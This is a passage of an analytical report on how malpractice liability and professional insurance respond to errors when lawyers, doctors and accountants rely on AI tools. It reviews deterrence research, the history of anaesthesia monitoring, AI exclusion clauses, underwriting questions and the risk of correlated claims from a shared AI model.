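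*Digital health AI adoption is outpacing the policies covering it* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a survey of 600 digital health executives by the insurer Beazley. The executives worried most about cyberattacks and the competence of their staff. But in Beazley's healthcare claims over the past decade, medical negligence was the most frequent and most expensive cause of loss, followed by improper supervision. The claims are better evidence of risk than the executives' worries, though Beazley has a financial interest in the subject because it sells this insurance.

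Neither ranking shows how many claims involved AI. A claim against a doctor who accepted a chatbot's wrong diagnosis would fall under negligence, and a claim against a clinic that let an AI answer patients unchecked might fall under supervision. Beazley warns that one injury involving AI could lead to claims under medical, cyber, technology and general liability policies at once. An insurer that counted claims by policy could count the same injury four times or miss the connection between the claims. Hogan Lovells found little case law on patients' claims about AI, so court decisions do not supply the missing figures.

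Accountants can also face negligence claims over their use of AI. However, the incidents that have attracted attention involve published reports rather than audits. Deloitte repaid part of its fee to the Australian government without a lawsuit. Hale (2026) reported in June, in *A major KPMG report on AI*, that a KPMG publication about AI contained AI hallucinations. These cases show that large accounting firms can fail to check AI output, but they don't show how often an AI mistake causes a faulty audit or a claim.

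### Mistakes that nobody traces to AI

Fake citations dominate the public record partly because a judge can look them up. But the government's lawyers in *LNU* did not point out the fake cases in their opponents' brief, and one of the lawyers responsible for the brief discovered the error only while preparing for the hearing. ABA Journal reports that judges have begun to criticise lawyers who miss their opponents' fake citations, and in at least two cases have refused them legal fees or other relief.

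The Ninth Circuit judges thought subtler errors could do more harm in the long run. An AI may cite a real case for something it did not decide, or present an argument the court rejected as if it were the court's ruling. The judges cited 2024 tests in which legal research tools from Westlaw and Lexis hallucinated in 17% to 33% of their answers, with errors of this kind counted as hallucinations. Newer tools may do better, but their remaining mistakes may look like ordinary bad reasoning.

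Outside court, there may be no opponent or judge to check a lawyer's work. Suppose a solicitor uses AI to draft a ten-year lease, and the AI leaves out the tenant's right to leave after five years. Nobody notices until the tenant tries to leave in 2031. The tenant's new lawyers can see that the clause is missing, but not whether a person or a machine left it out. They have little reason to find out, because the solicitor is responsible either way. The insurer may record only a drafting error.

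A patient whose cancer was missed may not know that an AI cleared the scan, and may think that the tumour simply grew quickly. An auditor who relied on a faulty AI summary may never learn that it was wrong unless the company collapses and someone examines the working papers.

Professionals are responsible for their work however they produce it. This principle is fair to clients, who do not have to prove how a mistake happened, but it makes data on AI errors worse because courts and insurers have little need to record whether AI caused the mistake. Even in the American hallucination cases involving lawyers, where the court had at least considered AI, 466 of 587 entries do not identify the tool. Developers and other users therefore learn little about which products are failing.

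Claims data could also exaggerate AI's role if insurers label a claim "AI-related" whenever the professional used a chatbot for any part of the work. Insurers could reduce both errors by asking on every new claim, whether or not the client mentions AI, if the professional used it for the work and if its output contained the mistake.

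## Whether malpractice law has changed professional conduct

Malpractice claims involving AI are too recent, and insurers record them too poorly, to show whether fear of a lawsuit makes professionals use AI more carefully. Earlier changes in malpractice law offer better evidence, most of it about American doctors.

### How few injuries lead to claims

The Harvard Medical Practice Study compared injuries from hospital care in New York State with lawsuits. Localio, Lawthers and Brennan (1991) matched the medical records of 31,429 randomly sampled patients hospitalized in 1984 with malpractice claims from across the state. Reviewers read the records to find injuries caused by medical care and judged which resulted from negligence.

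Of 280 patients identified as having negligent injuries, eight had filed claims. Weighted to represent the whole state, the share was 1.53%, or about one in 65. The estimate is rough, but even the upper limit of its 95% confidence interval is 3.2%.

A more commonly quoted figure from the study is the statewide ratio of 7.6 negligent injuries to each claim (27,179 to 3,570). The share of negligent injuries that lead to a claim is lower than the one in eight this ratio seems to imply, because most of the claims in the sample came from patients whom the reviewers did not think negligence had injured. According to a malpractice insurer's critique, The Doctors Company's *Harvard Study Continues to Distort Healthcare Quality Debate*, the reviewers found no medical injury in 26 of the 51 claims and evidence of malpractice in only nine.

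A careless doctor is almost never sued, which in Shavell's model weakens the incentive to take care, and a careful doctor sometimes gets sued anyway. Sage and Underhill (2020), in *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care*, describe this as a problem of signal and noise, since doctors will become more careful only if they believe good care keeps them out of court. For doctors, some of this noise means worry and lost time more than lost money. According to a 2022 article by Studdert and Hall, quoted in Guts and Growth's *Fewer Malpractice Cases Per National Practioner Data Bank* (2022), about a third of claims settle with a payment and fewer than one in 20 reach a verdict. Patients drop the rest or courts dismiss them.

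The Harvard team also tried to measure deterrence directly. *The Poor State of Health Care Quality* (Hyman and Silver, 2005) reports the team's estimate that liability reduced negligent injuries by 29%, but the result was not statistically significant. The team later tried four measures of malpractice risk and two of outcome, could not agree on the right model, and never submitted the findings for publication.

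### Thirty-seven studies of liability and quality

In *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality*, Mello, Frakes and colleagues (2020) reviewed 37 studies published since 1990. The studies' measures of liability risk included insurance premiums, the number and size of paid claims, jury awards, and state laws that limit damages.

| Outcome | Studies | No association with liability risk | Some evidence of an association |
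|---|---|---|---|
| Obstetric outcomes, such as birth injuries | 16 | 9 | 7 |
| Deaths outside obstetrics | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Readmissions and avoidable admissions | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Other measures, such as safety indicators and patient satisfaction | 12 | 7 | 5 |

Mello and colleagues concluded that greater liability, at least in its current form, was not associated with better care. Sage and Underhill accept this but point to a weakness in the underlying studies. In 21 of the 37 studies, the measure of liability risk included the frequency of claims, their cost or the price of insurance, all of which rise when doctors are careless. If lawsuits make doctors more careful and careless doctors attract more lawsuits, the two effects can cancel out, and a study will then find no association between liability and care.

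Studies of changes in state law avoid most of this problem, but only if doctors notice the changes, and many do not seem to. A review called *Defensive Medicine* reports that 68% of physicians in the five states with the highest malpractice risk said they practised defensively, compared with 64% in the five states with the lowest. The 37 studies are therefore good evidence that small changes in liability make no visible difference to patients. They are much weaker evidence of what would happen without any liability, because few researchers have found a group of doctors who cannot be sued.

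### Military patients who could not sue

Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber studied the US Military Health System, where some patients could not sue their doctors. NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018) summarises their study, which used the records of nearly 12 million people from 2003 to 2013. Federal law barred active-duty personnel from suing over treatment by military doctors on a base, but they could sue over treatment at a civilian hospital. Their families and retired personnel could sue in either case.

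Military hospitals may practise differently for reasons other than the bar on suing. To adjust for this, Frakes and Gruber measured the difference between care on and off base for active-duty patients, then subtracted the same difference for families and retired personnel, who could sue wherever they were treated. If, for example, care on base cost 8% less for active-duty patients and 3% less for the others, the bar on suing would account for the remaining five percentage points. As a second test, they looked at base hospital closures, which sent many active-duty patients to places where they could sue.

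Both methods showed that patients who could not sue received about 5% less inpatient care. They had 22% less diagnostic testing, but there was no evidence that they were more likely to die or return to hospital. This is the best evidence for defensive medicine, meaning care that doctors provide mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Fear of being sued led doctors to provide more care, apparently without helping patients much.

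Frakes and Gruber warn that military doctors are more likely than other doctors to be on salary and that service members are healthier than most patients. Another reason for caution is that the base hospitals also treated families who could sue, so their doctors may have kept up careful habits with everyone. Doctors might be less careful at a hospital where no patient could sue.

### Changing the standard instead of the damages

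Frakes has also studied changes in the standard of care the law requires of doctors. American states traditionally judged doctors by the customary practice of their own locality. Most switched to a national standard in the second half of the twentieth century, after which a doctor could no longer defend an unusual practice by showing that it was common locally. Because the states switched at different times and from different starting points, researchers can compare each one, before and after the change, with states whose law stayed the same.

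Frakes (2013), in *The Impact of Medical Liability Standards on Regional Variations in Physician Behavior*, estimated that the switch closed 30% to 50% of the gap between state and national rates of various treatments and tests. If doctors in one state performed a procedure on 30 of every 100 eligible patients, and the national figure was 20, the state's figure would fall to between 25 and 27. Frakes and colleagues (2015), in *Do Physicians Respond to Liability Standards?*, found that local surgery rates also moved towards the national rate, especially in rural counties.

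Following national practice does not necessarily improve care, so Frakes and Jena (2015), in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Healthcare Quality?*, looked at avoidable admissions, cancer screening, injuries to mothers in childbirth, and hospital deaths from conditions such as heart attacks. Quality rose substantially in states where it had been low and the national standard demanded more, but did not fall where it had been high and the new standard would have tolerated worse care. Caps on damages for pain and suffering had little effect on any of the measures. The published version, *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality* (2016), concludes only that quality may improve when the law demands more.

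Frakes and Jena liken a new standard to a new speed limit and a damages cap to a smaller fine. Changing the standard might matter more to doctors, for two reasons. First, insurers pay the damages and usually don't adjust a doctor's premium for that doctor's own claims, so a smaller award saves the doctor little. Second, where custom sets the standard, only doctors who fall below their colleagues' usual practice risk a penalty, so even a huge one gives the majority no reason to improve. A new standard, by contrast, can make a whole region's ordinary practice negligent.

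Another possible explanation, that the caps were too weak to test anything, now looks less likely. Earlier studies disagreed about whether caps reduced the number of lawsuits, but *The Impact of Medical Malpractice Reforms* (2020) concludes that they materially reduce both claims and payouts, with a more modest effect on defensive medicine.

Doctors barely know their state's law, so it is still puzzling that they would respond to a change in its wording. Hospital lawyers, insurers and expert witnesses may have told them about the change. Shared training and journals were also making medical practice more uniform across the country in these decades, and the states where this happened fastest may have been the first to change their law. If so, some of the convergence would have happened without the legal changes.

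### How anaesthesia became safer

Supporters of malpractice liability often cite anaesthesia, where claims helped produce a new standard. In the 1970s, anaesthesia accounted for about 3.5% of American malpractice claims but 11% of their cost, according to *Anesthesiologists’ Malpractice Premiums Declining* (Pierce, 1989). A patient who goes without oxygen for a few minutes can die or suffer permanent brain damage.

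Harvard's teaching hospitals insured themselves, and their insurer began to ask whether such accidents were preventable. Eichhorn, Cooper and colleagues (1987), in *From the Literature*, describe what followed. A committee of anaesthetists went through past claims and incidents and concluded that closer monitoring would have prevented many of them. In 1985 the nine hospitals made a minimum level of monitoring compulsory:

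- An anaesthetist had to be present throughout.
- Someone had to measure blood pressure and heart rate at least every five minutes.
- The heart's electrical activity had to stay on display.
- Staff had to monitor breathing and circulation continuously, with an alarm in case the patient became disconnected from the ventilator.

Insurance data from across the country showed that even basic monitoring was missing in many accidents, although most anaesthetists would probably have said that they already did everything the rules required. The department expected resistance but met none, according to *Standards for patient monitoring during anesthesia at Harvard Medical School* (1986), which also expressed the hope that the rules would slow the "explosive increases" in lawsuits and premiums.

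The American Society of Anesthesiologists adopted similar national standards in 1986, and insurers began to reward doctors who followed them. *Anesthesiologists’ Claims, Insurance Premiums Reduced* (Turpin, 1990) describes a 1987 agreement in Massachusetts in which anaesthetists promised to follow the standards and to use two newer devices where appropriate. These were the pulse oximeter, which measures oxygen in the blood through the skin, and the capnograph, which measures carbon dioxide in the breath. In return they got 15% or 20% off their premiums, depending on the type of policy. As claims fell, the insurer also lowered its risk rating for participants. Their basic premium fell from $24,268 to $17,219 by 1990, and the 20% discount reduced it to about $13,800. In Texas the discount grew from 6% to 25%, and a Louisiana insurer made pulse oximeters compulsory.

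Injuries seemed to fall sharply. According to Turpin, the Massachusetts insurer had averaged six to eight claims a year for oxygen deprivation since 1975 but received none between January 1988 and March 1989. Pierce gives a much higher earlier figure, 27 major claims in the 18 months to the end of 1986, but agrees that there were none in 1988.

### How much of the improvement was due to liability

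A fall in claims does not prove that care became safer. Paid claims against American doctors fell by 75% in 20 years, and Studdert and Hall suggest that the reasons may include laws that restrict lawsuits and greater openness about errors. If claims in Massachusetts vanished within months of the 1987 agreement, care there may have started to improve before it, because patients often take a year or more to bring a claim.

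There is little direct evidence on injuries. Islam and Auerbach found only two studies rigorous enough to include in their review, *The Impact Of Intraoperative Monitoring On Patient Safety*. One counted 11 major accidents due solely to anaesthesia in more than a million operations at the Harvard hospitals between 1976 and 1988. Only one of these accidents happened after the standards took effect, but the difference was not statistically significant. If the operations were spread evenly over the period, about a quarter took place under the standards, and by chance alone that quarter would include at most one of the 11 accidents about one time in five.

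The other study was a randomised trial of pulse oximetry in 20,802 surgical patients. Doctors using the device detected more episodes of low oxygen, but their patients did not have fewer complications or deaths. The trial was far too small to show whether oximetry prevents deaths. If anaesthesia kills one patient in 10,000, only about two patients in the whole trial would have died from it. *Peri-operative pulse oximetry in low-income countries* cites a review in which oximetry reduced episodes of low oxygen by 33% to 67%, so the device plausibly saves some lives.

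Liability was only one of several pressures. *Tribute to Dr. Takuo Aoyagi, inventor of pulse oximetry* lists the high cost of insurance alongside better devices, earlier research on anaesthetic accidents and a 1982 television documentary warning that 6,000 patients would die or suffer brain damage. Pierce, who led the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation, credited much of the change to standards and monitors but acknowledged that better training might also explain it. In Colorado, an insurer issued guidelines without requiring anyone to follow them or offering discounts, and it also reported fewer claims.

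Hyman and Silver are still right that this history contradicts the common view that lawsuits only make doctors hide their mistakes. Harvard's insurer had a financial reason to ask about accidents, and its past claims helped the committee find a pattern. But expensive claims alone were not enough. Several specialties in Massachusetts asked for the same kind of discount, but regulators accepted only anaesthesia as a suitable test. Anaesthesia had a few recurring causes of disaster, affordable equipment that could detect them, and leaders willing to tell colleagues how to work. Liability probably made the reform happen sooner and spread faster, though nobody can say how many lives that saved.

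### Lawyers and auditors

Lawyers and auditors may respond to liability differently from doctors. Carelessness in court papers should be harder to hide than carelessness in a hospital, because the opposing side reads the papers. Claims against auditors are rare, but a single one may be large enough to threaten the firm's survival. Limits on damages could therefore affect auditors more than doctors, whose insurers pay nearly all the damages.

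Audit would also be a good place to test deterrence, because researchers could compare inspectors' grades before and after a change in auditors' liability. They would not have to use claims to measure both the threat of liability and the quality of the work, a practice that has undermined many of the medical studies.

### When the technology changes faster than claims settle

The findings on national standards suggest that courts and professional bodies will influence the use of AI more by specifying what careful checking involves than by increasing damages. A doctor who knows only that AI mistakes could be expensive may respond defensively. In the military study, this meant ordering more tests. With AI, it could mean investigating every warning the software raises, especially since mock jurors judge radiologists harshly for overruling a correct warning. Hospitals already have trouble with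 alarms. Islam and Auerbach cite a study of an intensive care unit where an alarm sounded every 37 minutes and 72% of alarms led to no change in treatment.

Claims are a poor guide to the faults of a particular AI model. Harvard's committee could learn from old accidents because patients' need for oxygen did not change between 1976 and 1985. Suppose an AI tool misses a certain kind of tumour in 2026, the patient finds out in 2028 and the claim settles in 2030. By then the developer will probably have replaced the model several times. Hospitals might learn from the settlement about a fault that no longer exists, while the current version has a different fault that has not yet led to a claim.

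Old claims can still reveal bad working habits, such as installing an update without testing it or letting software clear scans that nobody looks at. A standard that addresses these habits would last longer than one that prescribes how many of a model's answers to check. Hospitals and firms need to learn about the faults of current models faster than lawsuits allow. The Harvard committee studied incidents as well as claims, and a hospital could do the same by recording each AI error that a doctor catches before it hurts anyone.

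Individual doctors can do little of this work, because the hospital usually buys the tool, decides when to update it and holds the records. Mello and colleagues favour making hospitals primarily liable for malpractice on their premises, and Sage and Underhill agree that this would probably improve the quality of care more than suing doctors individually. Both were writing about medical errors in general, but the argument is stronger for AI because one faulty setting can affect every patient in the hospital.

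## What insurers cover, exclude and demand

Whether a doctor or a hospital is liable for a mistake, an insurer usually pays most of the damages. Insurers therefore have a financial reason to make their customers more careful. For example, they gave discounts to anaesthetists who followed new monitoring standards. They can also protect themselves more cheaply by refusing to cover AI mistakes.

### Insurers as private regulators

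Ben-Shahar and Logue argued in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012) that private insurers sometimes regulate safety better than governments do. They thought competition would push insurers to solve moral hazard, the problem economists usually worry about, in which insurance makes people careless because somebody else will pay. An insurer that discovers a cheap precaution can require it, charge lower premiums and take customers from its rivals.

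Their condensed version for the Cato Institute gives the examples of pollution insurers, who send engineers to examine landfills, and car insurers, who often take 20% off the premium for an anti-theft transmitter. A discount can work better than a rule because each customer decides whether the precaution is worth its cost. For example, clinics might be able to pay a radiologist $50,000 a year to check an AI tool's readings. An insurer that knew how each clinic used the tool could offer $100,000 off the premium where the checks prevented that much harm, and $20,000 off where the scans were low-stakes. Only clinics offered the larger discount would pay for the checks, so the checks would be made only where they prevented more harm than they cost.

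Critics reply that insurers mostly offset the carelessness that insurance itself causes. If a law firm becomes careless because it is insured, and the insurer's conditions make it careful again, its clients are no safer than if it had never bought cover. To make them safer than that, an insurer needs data on which precautions work, but rivals may copy whatever it learns. This criticism is strongest for firms rich enough to pay their own damages. An uninsured professional who could never pay a large judgment has less to fear from one, so even a moderately attentive insurer might make that person more careful.

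*Regulation by Liability Insurance* describes in more detail how insurers treated lawyers and doctors before AI. Baker and Swedloff (2013) looked for insurers' use of seven tools: pricing, choosing whom to insure, contract terms, control of claims, safety advice, research and education, and work with public regulators. The evidence was thin, and they offered their account as groundwork for interviews.

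Lawyers' insurers seemed to use most of these tools, at least with larger firms. Some ran telephone hotlines, audited firms' management or asked how firms checked for conflicts of interest. But the largest mutual insurer of law firms charged a flat rate per lawyer. It controlled risk partly by refusing to renew policies, as it had done with 20 firms since 1992.

Insurers did less to influence individual doctors, whose premiums depended on their specialty and location but generally not on the precautions they took. The political efforts of doctors' insurers had aimed mainly to limit lawsuits. Baker and Swedloff thought this might be a better investment for insurers than preventing injuries, which barely reduces claims because so few injured patients sue.

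Gun violence is the extreme case, because liability policies exclude nearly all claims over it and insurers do almost nothing to prevent it. Baker and Swedloff concluded that nobody should expect insurers to regulate a risk they exclude. The same would be true of AI mistakes, so it matters a great deal whether professional policies exclude them.

### Silent policies and three kinds of exclusion

Most professional policies do not mention AI. A policy that covers negligent legal advice normally covers it whether the lawyer relied on a chatbot or a textbook. Insurers call this silent cover, and Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* explains that it usually depends on the legal nature of the claim rather than the technology. Silent cover benefits professionals, but an insurer may dispute it or change the policy wording.

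The American insurer W. R. Berkley wrote the broadest exclusion. Its "absolute" clause, reproduced in National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*, removes cover for claims arising from the actual or alleged use of AI "by any person or entity". It extends to inadequate AI training and to failing to notice content that somebody else made with AI. According to the National Law Review, Berkley intends the clause for both professional policies and policies that protect company directors. However, the clause refers repeatedly to "the Company" and the Company's disclosures, which suggests that the drafters had directors mainly in mind.

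Hamilton, another insurer, excludes only generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content on request. Policyholder Pulse quotes the exclusion, which applies to claims "in any way involving" such tools. Software that only marks suspicious areas on a scan for a radiologist probably falls outside Hamilton's definition, but Berkley's includes any system that infers predictions or recommendations from data.

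The third kind is a set of standard forms from Verisk, whose Insurance Services Office drafts policy wording for much of the American market. Insurers have been able to add these forms since January 2026, but only to general liability policies. Those policies cover claims such as a client slipping on a wet floor or an advertisement defaming a rival, but usually not professional negligence. Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* describes the widest form, which applies to bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury. A narrower form, the Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), applies only to personal and advertising injury. A law firm could have either form in its general liability policy and still have full cover for AI mistakes under its malpractice policy.

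### One lease, three policies

Suppose an American lawyer advises a client who is buying a restaurant. The lawyer asks a chatbot to summarise the lease and never reads the original. The summary leaves out the landlord's right to end the lease after two years. The landlord uses that right, and the client sues the lawyer for $400,000.

Suppose a lawyer uses a chatbot and its mistake causes a client a loss. If the lawyer's policy has a $1 million limit and is silent on AI, the insurer defends the lawyer and pays the client. But Haynes Boone, a law firm, found a policy that excludes any claim "in any way involving any actual or alleged use" of generative AI by the insured. Under that clause, the insurer covers neither the damages nor the defence costs. The lawyer has to pay both, and the client may collect very little.

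Small changes to the facts can alter the result:

| What happened | Silent policy | Clause quoted by Haynes Boone | Berkley's clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lawyer relied on the chatbot's faulty summary | Covered | Excluded | Excluded |
| The lawyer misread the lease and used a chatbot only to polish an email about it | Covered | Disputed | Disputed |
| The seller's agent used a chatbot to write the summary, and the lawyer relied on it | Covered | Covered | Excluded |
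| The client wrongly alleges that the lawyer used a chatbot | Covered | Possibly excluded | Possibly excluded |

The polished email is the hardest case. An insurer could cite a 2015 ruling by a federal court in California, which read "in any way involving" very broadly. *Broad Lead-In Language Precludes Coverage for Lawsuit*, an account by the winning insurer's law firm, describes the case, in which a client lost more than $3 million on life insurance bought with borrowed money. The agent's professional policy excluded claims involving such financing, so the agent had no cover. That financing was central to the client's loss, but the email had nothing to do with the misread lease.

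The lawyer could reply that courts read exclusions narrowly and will not enforce one that defeats the purpose of the policy. United Policyholders' *Policyholders Should Negotiate To Limit AI Exclusions At Renewal* (2026) makes this argument about a firm that used AI only in its marketing. The lawyer ought to win, though perhaps only after paying for a second lawsuit. Limiting the exclusion to claims "arising out of" AI use would help only partly. The Legal Intelligencer's *The Continued Rise of Generative AI Exclusions in Commercial Insurance Policies* (2026) warns that courts read those words broadly, requiring only some causal connection.

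An exclusion can also affect work a professional has already done. Professional policies usually cover claims made during the policy period, whenever the mistake happened. A firm that accepts an AI exclusion at its 2027 renewal could therefore lose cover for advice it gave in 2025, when its policy did not mention AI.

AI exclusions give both sides in a malpractice case a reason not to mention AI. The client wants the insurer to pay, so the client's lawyers will sue over, for example, a failure to read a lease, and leave out the chatbot. Baker and Swedloff noticed that exclusions in doctors' policies had probably encouraged plaintiffs to frame their claims this way. If the same happens with AI, insurers will record fewer AI mistakes at a time when they need the data to price them.

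### Partial cover and supervised use

An insurer can cap its payments for AI claims with a sublimit, a lower limit within the main one, so a policy described as covering AI may still pay little of a client's loss. Suppose the restaurant lawyer's $1 million policy has a $100,000 sublimit for AI claims, and defence costs count towards it. If the insurer spends $80,000 on the defence, only $20,000 remains for a client who lost $400,000.

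A carve-back restores part of the cover that an exclusion takes away. United Policyholders advises firms to negotiate for one if they cannot get the exclusion removed. An obvious version would restore cover whenever a professional reviewed the AI's output before using it, which would make the duty to verify a condition of insurance.

That would give lawyers a strong reason to check, but it would fail the client in the lease example. The lawyer never read the lease, so the carve-back would not apply and the client would go unpaid. Malpractice insurance exists largely to pay for such carelessness. A better carve-back would cover a lawyer who ignored the firm's checking policy, provided the policy was sensible and the firm had trained its staff. The insurer could still raise the firm's premium afterwards.

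### How far exclusions have spread

The Information reported on 23 April 2026 that state insurance regulators had approved more than 80% of requests from subsidiaries of large insurers to exclude AI-related damages from corporate policies. This is the most widely repeated figure on AI exclusions. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites it and adds that more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026.

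This is a share of requests, not policies. Insurers don't have to use an exclusion once it is approved, and AIG, for example, has said it has no current plans to use the one it filed. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reported in July that nobody would know how widely insurers were using exclusions until more policies came up for renewal.

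We also can't infer much about malpractice cover from the figure. In May 2026, Insurance Insider US reported that most professional policies were still silent on AI and that exclusions were not widespread. Brokers had seen sweeping exclusions in some policies for lawyers, architects and medical facilities, and Hamilton had been using them since 2024. One broker thought that long relationships with clients had kept other insurers from adding them. Lawyers may lose silent cover first, since underwriters in the EPIC survey that Snape described reported rising losses as the legal profession adopts AI. By November, Lucas (2026) was reporting in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* that exclusions were spreading through both general and professional policies.

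Other evidence is easy to misapply in the same way. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Its coding is based on insurers' public statements, which may differ from what a contract covers. The six older types of policy it examined do not include malpractice cover for lawyers or doctors. CSIS describes a chart in which 90 of 112 combinations of AI risk and corporate policy count as excluded, but many of those combinations probably had no cover before AI either. An employment policy, for instance, has never paid for patent infringement.

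Some insurers, by contrast, are explicitly promising AI cover. Insurance Journal's *Markets/Coverages* (2026) reported in September that Beazley had confirmed AI cover in its cyber and technology policies. Technology policies mainly protect companies that sell software and related services, so this cover could help the developer of a legal research tool without helping the lawyer who relies on it.

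CSIS calls insurance the most important regulator of AI use in the United States and criticises it for regulating "by withdrawal". That may become true of general business cover, but it is premature for lawyers and doctors while most of their policies still do not mention AI. If exclusions spread, they will regulate AI use crudely, because a firm that checks every AI summary will lose the same cover as one that checks none.

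### What underwriters ask about verification

Underwriters, who decide whom to insure and at what price, can separate careful users from careless ones only if they ask about AI. Browne Jacobson's *Questions professional indemnity insurers should be asking about their clients' AI usage*, a British law firm's advice to insurers, suggests what to ask:

- **Law firms:** How do you monitor AI for hallucinations? Does a person review its output before it reaches a court or client? Do clients consent to its use?
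- **Accounting firms:** How do you verify AI-generated accounts, tax returns and audit reports? Who oversees AI-assisted sampling and judgments about materiality?
- **All firms:** Which tasks do you use AI for, what did you check about the supplier, and how far does the contract limit its liability?

The question about the supplier's liability could matter most. Browne Jacobson notes that professional policies commonly exclude claims where the firm has signed away the right to recover from someone else, and most AI suppliers limit their liability tightly. OpenAI's standard business terms, for example, cap it at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. A firm that pays $24,000 a year could recover no more than that, even if the tool caused a $2 million loss. Unless the insurer amends it, a professional policy that never mentions AI might therefore not cover an AI mistake.

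Firms have to answer insurers' questions about AI carefully, because in the United States an insurer may be able to cancel a policy if the firm misstated something important on its application. A managing partner who writes that the firm does not use AI may be wrong if an associate has used a personal ChatGPT account for work. United Policyholders recommends keeping an inventory of who uses AI and for what, which would also help the firm supervise its staff.

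Insurers should ask these questions, but they may not do so in practice. CSIS reports that Beazley's underwriters ask structured questions about AI governance as a condition of cover. But in a mid-2025 survey of 144 participants in the Lloyd's of London market, the organisers found that underwriters collected little data on AI use and that most answers rested on opinion.

### Whether checking AI lowers the premium

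No published figures seem to show that professionals who check AI output pay lower premiums. Soupel (2026), in *How AI Risks Can Affect Accounting Firms’ E&O Insurance*, reports that insurers increasingly consider how businesses use AI when they set premiums and terms. That could mean a discount for good controls, a surcharge for any use of AI, or only a longer application form.

Small practices are the least likely to get a discount for good AI checks. If a solo lawyer pays $3,000 a year and the checks would justify 10% off, the insurer can spend at most $300 verifying that the lawyer does them. That is too little for an office inspection, so the insurer has to rely on the application form. For a firm that pays $3 million, the same discount would be $300,000, which is enough to justify an inspection.

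Even a large insurer would struggle to learn how much to discount premiums for firms that check AI output properly. Suppose it covers 4,000 similar firms, half of which do, and that checking halves the annual chance of an AI-related claim from 1% to 0.5%. It would expect ten claims a year from the firms that check and 20 from the rest. If checking made no difference, chance would produce a gap that large in roughly one year in ten. The insurer would need to share data with its rivals or collect its own for several years, by which time most firms would be using different tools.

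The anaesthesia insurers had an easier task because they could look for a pulse oximeter in the operating room, and the injuries they wanted to prevent were expensive and well understood. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) is more optimistic about AI agents and argues that insurers can audit a customer's controls and stress-test its safeguards. Professional insurers could do something similar by planting errors in a sample of AI summaries and counting how many a firm's reviewers caught. This would measure checking directly, before a client lost money.

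### Compulsory cover and minimum terms

In England, insurers have much less freedom to exclude AI from solicitors' cover. The Solicitors Regulation Authority sets minimum terms for the insurance that solicitors' firms must buy. The terms require at least £2 million of cover for each claim, or £3 million for most incorporated firms, and limit the exclusions an insurer may use. An insurer could not add Berkley's clause unless the regulator changed the terms. Nor can an insurer refuse to pay a client because the firm gave wrong answers to the insurer's questions about AI, though it may be able to recover the money from whoever gave them. Chartered accountants in practice must also buy cover on minimum terms, which their institute approves.

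The protection has gaps. Browne Jacobson notes that freelance solicitors, a category that has existed since 2019, do not have to follow the minimum terms. A very large loss can also exceed the required limit.

Most American states do not require lawyers to buy malpractice insurance. Baker and Swedloff found in 2013 that only Oregon required it of every practising lawyer, and a state fund there provided the basic cover. Idaho began requiring it in 2018. Several states required it of lawyers who practise through limited liability entities, and more than half encouraged it by making lawyers disclose whether they had any.

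If an English solicitor negligently relies on a faulty AI summary and a client loses £400,000, the client can usually expect the solicitor's insurer to pay. In most American states, the client would have to hope that the lawyer had bought insurance without an AI exclusion. Disclosure rules would not reveal the exclusion, since a lawyer whose policy contains Berkley's AI exclusion could truthfully tell clients that the firm has malpractice cover. States could easily fix this by requiring lawyers to disclose AI exclusions too.

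Minimum terms protect clients, but they do not necessarily make solicitors more careful. Shavell showed that compulsory insurance improves care only if insurers can tell who is careful. But an insurer that cannot exclude AI bears the risk, so it has more reason to ask about verification than one that has excluded AI. It can also leave the solicitors' market, which 38% of insurers were considering in an earlier Browne Jacobson survey.

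### One flaw, hundreds of claims

Insurance depends on customers having accidents at different times. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 law firms, each with a 1% chance a year of a $1 million claim. It expects about ten claims a year, so a fair premium is $10,000 per firm. If the firms' mistakes are independent, the chance of more than 20 claims in a year is less than 1 in 500.

Now suppose all the firms use the same AI research tool. Ordinary mistakes give each firm a 0.5% chance of a claim. Each year there is also a 1% chance that a serious flaw in the tool, such as miscalculating a filing deadline, leads to claims against half the firms. The average is still about ten claims a year, but in 99 years out of 100 the insurer faces about five, and in the other about 500. That year costs the insurer about $500 million, 50 times what the firms pay in fair premiums.

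Insurers normally buy their own insurance, called reinsurance, against a bad year. Reinsurance works poorly for AI because the same flaw may produce claims against other insurers' customers at the same time. Leung and colleagues identify dependence on a few underlying models as the most clearly new problem that AI creates for insurers. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon has likewise warned in interviews that a single provider's mistake could turn into 1,000 or 10,000 losses.

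Using several suppliers may not solve the problem. In *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025), Li, Sarna and Lin, who work for the reinsurer Munich Re and its subsidiary Hartford Steam Boiler, simulated three situations in which different models make mistakes together. They found substantial correlations, especially when models shared algorithms, training data or an underlying model. Two rival legal research products built on the same language model could therefore give the same wrong deadline.

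Some AI mistakes are independent of one another. A chatbot that invents a case for one lawyer may give the next a real one, so these errors resemble ordinary carelessness. Human checking also helps if reviewers fail independently. If nine in ten of the affected firms looked up the deadline and corrected it, the 500 claims would fall to 50. Checking helps much less when a mistake is plausible enough that most reviewers accept it, and the experiments on automation bias suggest that such mistakes are common.

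A flaw in one popular AI product could bankrupt an insurer that has not limited its exposure, and leave clients unpaid even where cover is compulsory. Insurers could reduce this risk by recording which model each firm relies on and capping their total exposure to any one model. They could also use sublimits or exclusions, where the law allows. English insurers cannot use an AI exclusion to shift the risk onto solicitors' clients, so they would have to hold more capital, charge more or insure fewer firms that use the same tool.

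## Statutes that rely on, reserve or remove the licensed professional

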